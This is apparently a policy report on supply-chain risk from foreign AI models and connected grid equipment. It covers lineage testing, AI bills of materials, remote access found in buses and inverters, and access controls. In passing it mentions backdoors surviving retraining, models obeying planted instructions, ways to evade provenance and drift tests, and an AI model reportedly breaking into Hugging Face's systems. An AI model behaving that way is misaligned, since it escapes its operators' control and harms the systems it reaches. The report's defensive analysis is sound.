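Composer 2 is probably not an isolated case. In The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert said he had heard of many other prominent American start-ups beginning to train on Chinese models. This is hearsay, but it predates Composer 2 by four months.

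### What Airbnb and DoorDash disclosed

The committees learned more by asking companies for documents and briefings. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on its service providers' computers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash reported that it had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Bot Mutiny reports that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A search of their supplier invoices would therefore not have revealed the models.

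DoorDash's spending threshold wouldn't suit a grid company, where a model that costs very little to run could still advise on switching. DoorDash's estimates of replacement time are more useful. It could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but one that was part of a larger system could take up to six months. An operator can't make such an estimate unless it knows where its models are.

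A product can also contain more than one model. DoorDash's code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. An operator should ask a supplier to name every model in a product, because the supplier could truthfully name one and leave out another.

DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks model files against known hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. Uren finds this reassuring. These precautions make sense for a model from any country, but they don't reveal which model a supplier has put inside a product.

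### Hashes, signatures and file formats

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used formula. A match therefore shows that two files have identical contents, even if their names differ.

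If the domestic firm had merely renamed the Chinese model, the grid company could discover this by comparing the hashes of the two models' files. But a mismatch shows only that the files differ. Even brief further training, compression or conversion to another file format would change Product B's hash. The company also needs to get the reference hash from a source an attacker can't alter, because someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it.

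Model signing reduces that last problem. The developer signs the hashes of the model's files with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly those files. This helps against impostors who upload fake copies of well-known models, an attack that Plexal and GCSCC describe in their study of AI supply chains. The domestic firm's signature on Product B would confirm that the product came from the firm, but not which model the firm had started with. A signature also isn't evidence that a model is safe, since a dishonest developer can sign too.

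Secure file formats protect against model files that run code when loaded, like the malicious ones found on Hugging Face in 2024. Formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a description of them, so loading a file shouldn't start a hidden program. Some models also need separate program files, which the operator has to check like any other software. The operator can't tell from the format where a model came from or what it learned in training.

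### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the seller's records are missing or doubtful, a tester can compare the product's model with a suspected parent model. This works best when the tester has the weights of both. The grid company can read Product B's files on its own servers, unless the seller has encrypted them, and it can download the likely Chinese parents.

The tester can treat each layer of a model as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity between the same layer in both models. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two unrelated random lists of *d* numbers centred on zero, the similarity typically differs from zero by about 1/√*d*. For a layer of 16 million numbers, this is

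1/√16,000,000 = 0.00025

Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative model's similarity to its parent can stay close to 1. A similarity of 0.9 in a large layer would be far too high to be a coincidence. Real weights aren't perfectly random, so the tester should also measure the similarity between models known to be unrelated, as a baseline. A seller trying to hide the model's origin could rearrange its internal units without changing its answers, and the tester would have to undo the rearrangement before comparing the weights.

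For a hosted model such as Product A, the tester has only the outputs. One approach is to give the same prompts to the product and the suspected parent and count how often they continue with the same word. The tester then repeats this with *k* other models that are known to be unrelated to the product. If the suspected parent were just another unrelated model, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of agreeing with the product more than all the others do would be

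1/(*k* + 1)

With 19 comparison models, an unrelated suspect has a 5% chance of producing a false match. A tester who checked 40 unrelated suspects this way would expect about two false matches, so a long list of suspects requires more comparison models.

Similar outputs can also result from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. US agencies concluded in September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had done this to American models on an industrial scale. A test of outputs might therefore match a Chinese model with an American one even though they share no weights. Two models may also resemble each other because both descend from a third. A match would still give the grid company good reason to question the seller. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the tester may have left the real parent model out of the comparison, or heavy retraining may have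 hidden the resemblance.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials saves the operator some of this investigation by listing the models, data sources and software in a product, with their origins. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of components that many software suppliers already produce. In 2023, CISA argued that such lists should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

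In June 2025, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May 2026 with a list of minimum elements, which the German and Italian agencies had negotiated, according to the French agency ANSSI's note *G7*. TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* gives the seven groups of elements: the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For an operator worried about foreign suppliers, the most important element is model lineage, which Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) lists among the AI-specific additions.

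The table adapts these elements to Product B, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for Product B | How the grid company can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Written and signed by the domestic firm on 1 September 2026 | Verify the signature |
| Product | Maintenance assistant, version 2.3 | Compare with the installed version |
| Main model | The firm's own name for the model, its version and the hash of each file | Recompute the hashes on its own servers |
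| Lineage | Chinese developer, exact name and version of the original model, hashes of the original files, date and place of download | Compare the hashes with the developer's, then test for descent |
| Changes | Further training on maintenance records, then compression | Inspect the firm's training records |
| Licences | The Chinese developer's licence and the firm's own | Read both |
| Original training data | Unknown to the firm | No practical check |
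| Added training data | Equipment manuals, and fault reports from other customers (customers' names withheld) | Ask an independent auditor to see the records |
| Other components | A small American model that searches the manuals; a database; software libraries | Scan the installed files |
| Infrastructure | The grid company's servers, with a monthly online licence check | Monitor network traffic |
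| Security | Secure file format, filters on inputs, known vulnerabilities | Inspect the files and test the filters |
| Performance | Share of correct answers on a stated set of fault questions | Rerun the questions |

The small search model is easy to overlook because technicians never see its output directly, but it determines which pages of the manual the assistant reads. The licence entry matters too, because some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A seller that ignored the terms might have to change models at short notice.

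The two entries on training data follow a distinction in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA wrote this guidance with American and foreign partner agencies and published it in July, and it covers all kinds of software. SBOM authors should separate information they don't have from information they are withholding, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026). They should also list every component, however many layers down, whereas the 2021 guidance required only the top layer. Under the 2021 guidance, a firm that had bought a finished assistant from another company could have listed the assistant and left out everything inside it.

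The July guidance adds no fields specific to AI and names the accuracy of bills of materials as an area for further work, ExecutiveGov reports. Even if a seller filled in every field, the grid company might struggle to tell whether the entries were true. Automated tools can list files and software libraries, but if a model has been renamed, they can't tell from the new name which model it was derived from. They may record a hosted model only as a web address. Even an accurate entry for Product A would become outdated as soon as the supplier replaced the model.

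Current practice suggests that many suppliers would struggle to complete the table. Plexal and GCSCC, whose workshop included people from transport, finance and defence, found that many AI systems rely on open-source components whose origins nobody has tracked. Employees also use AI tools without approval, and a supplier's bill of materials would never list these. Of the 18 respondents to the study's survey, 28%, which would be five, reported changing vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

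An incomplete bill is still useful. If researchers publish a flaw in the Chinese original, a grid company with lineage records can quickly check whether any products it uses are built on that model. The G7 document stresses that a bill needs to work with security tools. *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, an article in the German magazine IT-Administrator, gives automated vulnerability scanners as an example. The article adds that national laws could make some of the elements compulsory in some G7 countries.

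### Contracts and public disclosure

Until then, an operator can make disclosure a condition of purchase. The contract can entitle the operator to compensation or cancellation if the seller's statement is false, though it doesn't prove that the statement is true. The grid company could require the firm to name every model in Product B, provide new hashes with each release and give notice before changing the original model. It could also reserve the right to have an independent laboratory compare the weights. These terms are less useful if the firm bought the model from someone else and doesn't know its origin, so the contract should also require the firm to obtain the same promises from its own suppliers.

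*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees want to go further. They recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, alongside proposals to bar Chinese models from some uses. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to reduce their initial costs. DoorDash's precautions suggest that "always" is too strong, but if Montgomery is mostly right, few utilities will pay for disclosure that the law doesn't require.

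The Trump administration is considering a simpler rule that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim is to discourage its use without banning it. The notice would be of limited help to a grid company, which needs to know the exact model in each product. It also wouldn't reveal a European operator's dependence on American models. Because the rule is meant to embarrass companies, it could give some a reason not to investigate where their suppliers' models come from.

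### Does origin matter after retraining?

Some experts think this effort is misdirected. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. It also points out that after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers because hosted models had blocked the work.

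Sacks is largely right about data, since the Chinese developer receives none from Product B. But moving a model to a trusted server doesn't change what it has learned. Plexal and GCSCC warn that organisations using pre-trained models inherit behaviour they don't fully understand or control, and the sleeper-agent experiments showed that a backdoor can survive further training. The Atlantic Council's examples are a good argument against rules that classify every model as Chinese or not, but a weaker one against lineage records, which can separately list the original developer, the firm that changed the model and the host.

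How much of the original model's behaviour survives depends on the behaviour and on how thoroughly the firm retrained the model. The grid company can measure this by running the same tests on the original and on Product B. If the original obeyed planted instructions in 20% of trials and Product B in 2%, the firm's changes would have removed most of that weakness. The company needs the original's exact name and version to make this comparison. Knowing only that the model is Chinese is not enough, because DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models performed differently in CAISI's hijacking tests.

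## What can suppliers still reach after their equipment is installed?

The grid company needs to know what the manufacturer's update channel can reach inside each battery controller (Product C) before relying on the controllers. Investigators have asked the same question about buses, solar inverters and port cranes.

Their findings mostly concern what a supplier could do through a connection, and much less what a supplier has done. An engineer can establish what is possible by opening a device and tracing where its modem leads. Proving that a supplier has used the connection takes other evidence, such as a record of the command or a failure with no other explanation. Years of normal service don't show that a supplier can't stop a device, because it may never have tried.

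### The Oslo bus test

The most detailed public test took place in Norway in the summer of 2025. Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, put two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the testers wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether a supplier could interfere with their operation.

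On surveillance the result was reassuring. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone outside the bus.

Yutong could use a mobile connection in its bus, through a Romanian SIM card, for software updates and diagnostics. The connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. According to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*, the testers did not think anyone could use the connection to steer the bus into an accident. The VDL bus could not receive updates over a network.

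The experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Ruter doesn't explain what the flaws allowed, but an outsider who took over such a platform could gain the same access as the manufacturer. Hackers exploited SolarWinds' updates in a similar way in 2020.

Ruter did not report stopping the bus through the mobile connection, and it told the press that the risk was theoretical and that it had recorded no safety incidents, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). The test covered only one bus from each manufacturer, and one was three years older than the other, so it can't separate the effect of the manufacturer's country from the effect of the bus's age. Ruter has stressed that its findings apply to connected vehicles in general, according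 to The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*.

Yutong replied that remote control was technically impossible. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company's reasons are that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort functions, screens and diagnostics, not the systems that control the vehicle. Yutong keeps European vehicle data on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt.

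These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Yutong was describing what its updates do and who approves them, while Ruter was describing where the connection leads. If the modem can reach the power controls, only company policy stops Yutong from changing them. If some component blocks such changes, Yutong is right and could prove it by letting an independent laboratory try to make one.

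The number of ways into a bus is also in some doubt. Ruter found a single route to the critical functions and considered it easy to isolate. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, are more cautious. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, a Norwegian project on connected-vehicle security. The two point out that Ruter's tests never demonstrated removing the SIM card, and that signals can also enter a modern vehicle by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite. A manufacturer could also hide an electronic SIM on a chip. Further tests were due in autumn 2026. The Yutong bus may well have had several connections, only one of which reached critical functions, but that would have to be checked again on each new model.

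### The Danish and British follow-ups

Denmark began its own review within weeks. Movia, which runs bus services in the Copenhagen region, had 469 Chinese electric buses, 262 of them from Yutong, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Movia's Jeppe Gaard told NBC News that any electric bus or car whose software is online can in principle be deactivated remotely (reported in Thubron, *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down*). Movia wrote in a note published by Københavns Kommune, Copenhagen's municipal government, that the Danish civil protection agency rated the threat of cyber espionage against transport as very high but knew of no specific threat from Chinese buses.

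Movia then hired the consulting firm EY to assess the buses on its routes, which came from Chinese makers and from European ones such as Volvo, MAN and VDL. In findings published in September 2026, EY concluded that the risks are real but manageable, and found no evidence that Asian manufacturers generally have lower standards (Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026)). It found that the risks come from remote connections, software updates and driver assistance, whoever makes the bus, though some manufacturers had more mature security practices than others.

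Yutong has cited its top marks in this assessment as an answer to its critics. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, and Yutong's 100% score in the software-update category was for "documented alignment". Good update procedures keep outsiders from sending a false update, but they offer much less protection against the manufacturer, which is entitled to send updates.

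The EY assessment doesn't refute Ruter's test, because Ruter traced a connection in one Chinese bus, while EY compared what many manufacturers say about their security. It is quite possible that Yutong can reach its buses and that its documented security is as good as Volvo's.

In Britain, the Department for Transport and the National Cyber Security Centre investigated the same buses. Transport Secretary Heidi Alexander told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that Yutong had made just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, or about 2% of all buses but about 12% of the 5,000 electric ones. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), she considered the risk under control because workshops install the software updates, rather than the manufacturer sending them remotely, and because the national vehicle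 approval agency judged that these arrangements met the government's expectations. Lightwood (2026), a junior minister, told Parliament in *Buses* that Britain had also introduced two United Nations regulations in November 2025, one on vehicle cybersecurity and one on software updates.

If the workshop rule holds, a Yutong bus in England differs from the one Ruter tested inside a mountain, even if the two look identical. But a rule about how updates are installed doesn't establish that the bus has no modem, or that the modem can't reach the power controls. Singapore's transport authority went further in late 2025, saying that the country's Yutong buses cannot receive updates over the air and that nobody can control them remotely. The transport ministry later said that manufacturers had given assurances and that independent technical assessments were under way, EconoTimes reports.

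### Radios in solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or a battery into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters have a documented remote connection for maintenance, and utilities usually install firewalls to prevent them from communicating directly with China. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take such equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of its sources said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Such a radio could bypass the firewall.

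The evidence was thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and could not find out how many devices the experts had examined. The trade publication pv magazine (2025) said it could not verify the claims. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (Schneier, 2025) and asked for more details and credible named sources. China's embassy in Washington accused critics of stretching the concept of national security.

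Later accounts can make the story seem confirmed, but repeating it adds no evidence. Just Security's *Securing Solar* describes security experts finding the devices in equipment "throughout the United States", but Reuters gave no figures to support that claim. To confirm the allegation, a named laboratory would have to publish the models it opened and show whether each radio had an antenna, had an active mobile subscription, and was wired to the chip that controls the power. A manufacturer might use one circuit board for several products and leave an unused radio on it, which would be poor documentation but would not give the manufacturer a way in.

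In the same article, Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere from China, in an incident tied to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. Reuters could not determine how many inverters were affected. If the account is right, the incident is more informative than the radios. An ordinary supplier connection was enough, without any secret device, and the apparent motive was commercial, with no sign of an order from Beijing.

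### Modems on port cranes

In September 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on ship-to-shore cranes from ZPMC, the Chinese company that made most of those at American ports. They found cellular modems that the ports had not requested and the contracts did not mention. The committees said the modems were intended to collect usage data and called them "a significant backdoor security vulnerability". The Record notes that the study was Republican-led and did not specify the exact nature of the modems.

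A modem that sends usage data can't necessarily move or stop a crane. Ruter traced the SIM card's connection to the battery controls, and a comparable finding for the cranes would have to establish which commands the modem could deliver and to which part. The stronger point in the committees' report is that many contracts let other companies send critical internal components to ZPMC for installation, which gave ZPMC the opportunity to alter parts it hadn't made. That opportunity isn't evidence that ZPMC altered any. ZPMC had said earlier in 2024 that its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk to any port.

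### Which of these systems contain AI

These cases are precedents for onboard AI because a supplier would reach a model inside a device through the same modems and update channels. None of the published findings is about AI itself.

| System | How it was examined | Access reported | Reported use against customers | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus in Norway | Physical test of one bus | Mobile connection to battery and power controls | None | None in the findings; driver assistance is coming |
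| Chinese inverters and batteries in the US | Teardowns described by unnamed sources | Undocumented radios, number unknown | None through the radios; a separate shutdown in November 2024 | None in the findings |
| ZPMC cranes in the US | Congressional investigation | Modems that collect usage data | None | None in the findings |

Human drivers operate the Yutong buses (Fortune, 2025), and Ruter's experts compared current buses' technology to that of a 2016 car. The experts expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy, because the systems inside will be more closely connected and harder to isolate. Breivik and Tjomsland describe the change as a layer of software, controlled only by the manufacturer, between the driver and the vehicle.

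AI would also make updates harder to check. With effort, an engineer who intercepts an ordinary update can work out what the new code does. If the update replaces a model's weights, as one for Product C might, the engineer faces the same problem as anyone looking for a backdoor in a finished model.

Official findings on passenger cars are mostly judgements about what might happen. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department concluded that connected-car technology from companies tied to China or Russia posed an undue risk, and it restricted the technology without alleging that anyone had sabotaged a car. Fourteen members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to assess whether cars from the Chinese manufacturer BYD are a security threat, according to Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026). Their request adds no evidence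 about what BYD can reach in cars it has sold.

### Why many small devices can matter more than one power station

A single stopped bus or home battery is a nuisance. The danger is that one supplier could stop a great many at the same moment. Suppose a manufacturer can reach 600,000 home batteries, each of which is supplying 5 kilowatts (kW), and switches them all off:

600,000 × 5 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3 gigawatts (GW)

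The continental European grid is designed to absorb a sudden loss of up to 3 GW of supply. Supply and demand must match from second to second. When supply drops, the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz, and reserve power has to make up the difference within about half a minute. Grid operators keep 3 GW of this fast reserve, roughly enough to replace two of Europe's largest nuclear reactors. A 3 GW loss should therefore not cause a blackout if nothing else goes wrong. A larger loss, or a second one before the operators have restored the reserve, could cause customers to be cut off automatically.

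The size of the disturbance depends on what the batteries are doing when the command arrives:

change in power = batteries reached × share that respond × change per battery

If only a third of the 600,000 batteries were supplying power, switching them off would remove 1 GW. But a hostile command could also make batteries switch from supplying 5 kW to drawing 5 kW. Each would then change the balance between supply and demand by 10 kW, so 300,000 such batteries would reach 3 GW. This is a calculation of the fleet size needed, and it does not show that any supplier controls that many batteries.

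Grid planners can normally ignore failures of small devices because the failures are independent. If each of the 600,000 batteries had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, about 600 would fail, a loss of 3 megawatts. More than 700 would rarely fail. A shared update channel removes this independence because one faulty or hostile instruction can affect every battery at once. The loss could then be a thousand times larger, even though each battery is as reliable as before.

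A large power station is also much easier to watch than household batteries. Its staff may notice a strange command and refuse it, and regulators know where it is. The batteries belong to households, which don't count as operators of critical infrastructure and probably never check what their supplier can do. Removing Product C from its own sites wouldn't fully protect the grid company, since its customers may have bought the same controllers for their homes.

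Norway's government has a similar worry about buses. Countries with which it has no security cooperation, in practice China, made none of Norway's newly registered buses in 2018 but 65% of them in 2025, according to Bussmagasinet's *Norge* (2026). Buses from these countries make up 19% of the 12,603 now registered, or about 2,400. The transport ministry expects this share to reach 60% by 2033 if nothing changes, Világgazdaság's *Erre jobb, ha figyel Magyarország* (2026) reports, and fears that a cyberattack, an export ban or a shortage of parts could disable much of the fleet at once. The minister argues that the country needs buses for civilian and military purposes in a crisis or war (Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026)). The ministry says nobody has proved malicious Chinese interference. Its concern is Norway's dependence on Chinese suppliers, since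 a shortage of spare parts would cause trouble even if the buses had no remote connection.

### The case for keeping the connection

Engineers have good reasons not to disconnect everything. Breivik and Tjomsland worry about manufacturers' control but still call remote updates a great advantage, because the updates correct faults quickly without taking vehicles out of service. Remote updates also quickly fix security flaws, which anyone can exploit until the device receives the fix. In Finland, some bus companies have disconnected their Yutong buses from the network. Johanna Wallin of the Helsinki region's transport authority told MTV Uutiset that this disables remote diagnostics and may affect repairs under warranty.

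How much an operator loses by disconnecting devices depends on how easily it can reach them in person. Buses return to a depot every night, so Britain's practice of updating them in the workshop takes longer but is feasible. But updating 600,000 home batteries would take 200 technicians 300 working days, more than a year, if each visited ten homes a day. An attacker who learned about a flaw from the published fix could exploit it during that time in batteries the technicians had not yet reached.

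Limiting the update channel instead of cutting it off would also prevent some repairs. A channel restricted to comfort settings and screens, as Yutong describes its own, would be safer, but it could not fix a flaw in the charging software, because that fix requires an update that changes how the battery charges.

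## How is a supplier's continuing access limited and reviewed?

An operator that keeps a supplier's connection for repairs and updates can still decide what passes through it. In an access review, the operator makes this decision separately for each channel and sets an expiry date for each one. Approving the supplier as a whole is too broad, because a manufacturer may need to read a battery's temperature but not to switch the battery off.

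### The procedure

1. List every channel between the product and anyone outside the company: supplier logins, telemetry (measurements the product sends to its maker), updates, calls to a hosted model and mobile connections. For a device, the manual is not enough. Engineers should open one unit of each hardware version and look for radios, since American ports found modems on their cranes that no contract mentioned.
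2. Record who can use each channel, from which country and to do what. The record should name the user's employer as well as the location, because an engineer in Frankfurt may work for a company that takes orders from another government. It should also list everything the channel can carry, not only what the supplier says it sends.
3. Remove every channel that nobody can justify.
4. Route the remaining channels through a gateway that the operator controls. For human logins this is usually a jump host, a guarded computer that outsiders must log in to before they can reach anything else.
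5. Log each connection, and keep the logs where the supplier can't edit them.
6. Cut each channel and watch what happens to the product.
7. Set the date of the next review.

Encryption can make the fifth step almost useless. If a device encrypts its traffic all the way to the manufacturer's server, the gateway can record only the address, the time and the amount of data. A command to stop could be shorter than a routine acknowledgement, so the log would look normal during an attack. The operator needs the encryption to end at its own gateway so that it can read the traffic before passing it on. If the manufacturer refuses, the operator should assume the channel can carry any command.

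Time-limited sessions mainly reduce exposure to outsiders. A permanent connection is open 8,760 hours a year. If the supplier needs one two-hour session a month, the operator can open the connection for only 24 hours a year, or 0.3% of the time, which gives a thief with a stolen password far fewer chances to use it. The time limit restricts the supplier much less, because the supplier knows when the session will be and can send whatever it likes during it. For work on important equipment, someone from the operator should therefore watch the session and be able to end it.

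The test disconnection in the sixth step has to last longer than the longest gap between the product's contacts with its supplier. A product that checks its licence once a month will pass a one-day test but might stop working three weeks into a real disconnection.

Much of this follows ordinary practice for industrial equipment. CISA and its partner agencies applied it to AI in principles published on 3 December 2025. They advise operators to route any new remote connection for an AI system through their existing jump hosts, and to keep an inventory of AI components. They also advise logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's or another machine's. The principles are voluntary and set no deadlines or numerical limits, so operators have to choose their own. CISA acknowledges that existing AI standards are mostly suited to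 office systems.

### Hosted models

The supplier of a hosted model, such as the demand forecaster Product A, controls the model completely. The operator can limit only what it sends to the model, how it uses the outputs and how much it depends on them.

CISA recommends that operators push data out of the control network instead of letting an AI system connect to that network to collect it. The strictest version uses a one-way link, such as a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No command can travel back along it, whatever software the supplier runs. The link doesn't protect the data that leaves, so the grid company should also send as little as possible. For example, a regional demand forecast needs past consumption and weather data, but not the network diagram.

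The forecast can return to the planning office, on a separate network, where software rejects impossible values and a planner reviews the rest before anyone acts on them. These checks take minutes, which is fast enough for a forecast of tomorrow's demand. The delay is a good reason not to use a hosted model to control equipment from second to second.

Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a hosted model, but they eventually retire it. The operator can check for unannounced changes by submitting data from the same 100 past days every night and comparing the forecasts with the previous night's, which should be almost identical if nothing has changed. This would catch a careless supplier, but a dishonest one could recognise the repeated data and use the old model to process it, so some of the test days should vary.

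The operator also needs a fallback. CISA advises setting thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation or manual control. For Product A, the fallback could be a simple formula on the company's own computers that starts from demand on the same weekday last week and corrects for temperature. It would be less accurate, but planners could compare it with the supplier's forecast every day and switch to it if the two diverged too far. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, so planners should practise working without the supplier's forecast.

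### Models on the operator's own computers

A locally run model such as Product B, the maintenance assistant, needs no connection to its original developer, so the operator can put it on a server with no route to the internet. This also prevents a backdoor in the model from sending secrets out, but it doesn't prevent one from producing dangerous advice.

Each new release gives the supplier access again. Earlier test results may not apply to the new version, which is effectively a new product. The grid company should check the file against the supplier's signed hashes, rerun its tests on a separate computer and keep the old version in case it has to revert.

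Small declines in quality are difficult to detect. Suppose the current version answers 2% of fault questions wrongly, and the company wants to know whether a new version has doubled that to 4%. The company would need about 500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 questions, it would expect one error from the old version and two from the new, a difference too small to base a decision on.

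The other safeguards limit what a bad answer can do. Thapa and colleagues call this bounded deployment, in which the operator restricts a system's permissions, its connections and the damage it can cause, and requires human approval for important steps. Product B could be allowed to read manuals and fault reports but have no means of operating a switch. An engineer would check any switching advice against the written procedure. These limits don't depend on finding a backdoor, and they also protect against ordinary mistakes. They fail if technicians approve the advice without checking it, so the company should occasionally insert a wrong recommendation in a training exercise and see who notices.

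### Onboard systems

Updates are the hardest channel to manage for onboard systems such as Product C, the battery controllers. A digital signature lets the controller reject files from impostors, but not a harmful update from the manufacturer itself or from hackers inside its systems. The malicious SolarWinds update, for example, carried a valid signature. Requiring signatures from both the manufacturer and the operator is stronger, because neither can then install anything alone. Few operators could get a manufacturer to agree to this unless they asked before buying. If the controller doesn't require both signatures, the gateway can hold each update until the operator releases it.

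The operator can then install the update in stages. Say the grid company has 400 controllers, each managing a 250 kW battery, for a total of 100 megawatts (MW). If a bad update makes 5% of controllers fail within a week, the chance that at least one of *n* pilot controllers fails in that week is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 20 pilot controllers the chance is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. A pilot of 60 would put 15 MW at risk instead of 100 MW. But staging works only for faults that appear during the pilot. A hostile update could be set to activate six months later, when all 400 controllers would have it. Engineers can set the clock forward on an isolated controller, which might expose a trigger that depends only on the date, but not one that requires a message or an unusual grid condition.

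Staging also delays security fixes. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the company may reasonably cut the pilot to a few hours, or disconnect the controllers until the pilot ends. It should write that exception into the review beforehand, since a supplier or an intruder could otherwise claim urgency to skip the tests.

Measurements are easier to handle than updates. A small computer beside the battery can send copies of the controller's readings to the manufacturer over a one-way link, so the manufacturer can diagnose faults but can't send commands back.

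A separate limiter, made by a different company and with no outside connection, can restrict the damage if a command gets through anyway. If all 400 batteries switched at once from full discharge to full charge, their combined output would change by 200 MW within seconds. A limiter that let each battery's output change by only 10% of its rated power per minute would spread this over 20 minutes, giving the control room time to respond. However, batteries often earn money by reacting within seconds when the grid's frequency drops, and a limited battery couldn't offer that service. The company could exempt some batteries and treat their combined power as the amount it is prepared to lose.

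CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, but Product C makes decisions too often for a person to approve each one. Its fallback would be a fixed charging schedule stored in the controller, or an ordinary controller that takes over when the AI's decisions leave a safe range.

### Lithuania's limit on remote control

The safeguards above depend on the operator choosing to adopt them, but Lithuania has made one of them compulsory. According to the European Solar Manufacturing Council's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*, the law covers solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kW. It bars companies from countries that Lithuania's national security strategy lists as threats, including China, from having remote access that lets them change a plant's output or switch it on or off. Grid operators may not connect a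 plant that breaks this rule. The council represents European manufacturers, which benefit when governments restrict their Chinese competitors.

Parliament passed the law in November 2024 by 79 votes to one, with six abstentions, as LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024) reports. The energy ministry then counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the threshold. New plants have had to comply since 1 May 2025. Existing ones had until 1 June 2026, and grid operators can now disconnect those that don't comply, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026).

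Lithuania is still developing its enforcement. kl.lt's *Kaip vyksta saulės elektrinių auditai?* reports that a decision by the energy regulator requiring audits of plants above 100 kW took effect in spring 2026. In a 2026 bill, the government proposed that grid operators report the details of any shortcoming they find in a running plant to the regulator and the plant's operator. An official at the regulator would assess the report and issue a binding order.

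Lithuania's law restricts manufacturers' access to solar and wind parks, but owners can still buy and install Chinese equipment. According to pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*, the law applies to updates, maintenance and configuration changes that manufacturers make "without involving a third party". pv Europe also reports that Lithuania considered banning Chinese equipment from the parks altogether but dropped the idea, and that low prices had made the equipment popular.

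This exception keeps repairs possible but limits what the law can achieve. A Lithuanian service company could hold the password and install the manufacturer's updates. The manufacturer would then lose its most dangerous ability, which was to stop a plant immediately and on its own. But the service company probably couldn't tell if an update contained a hidden instruction, so it would need to install updates in stages too.

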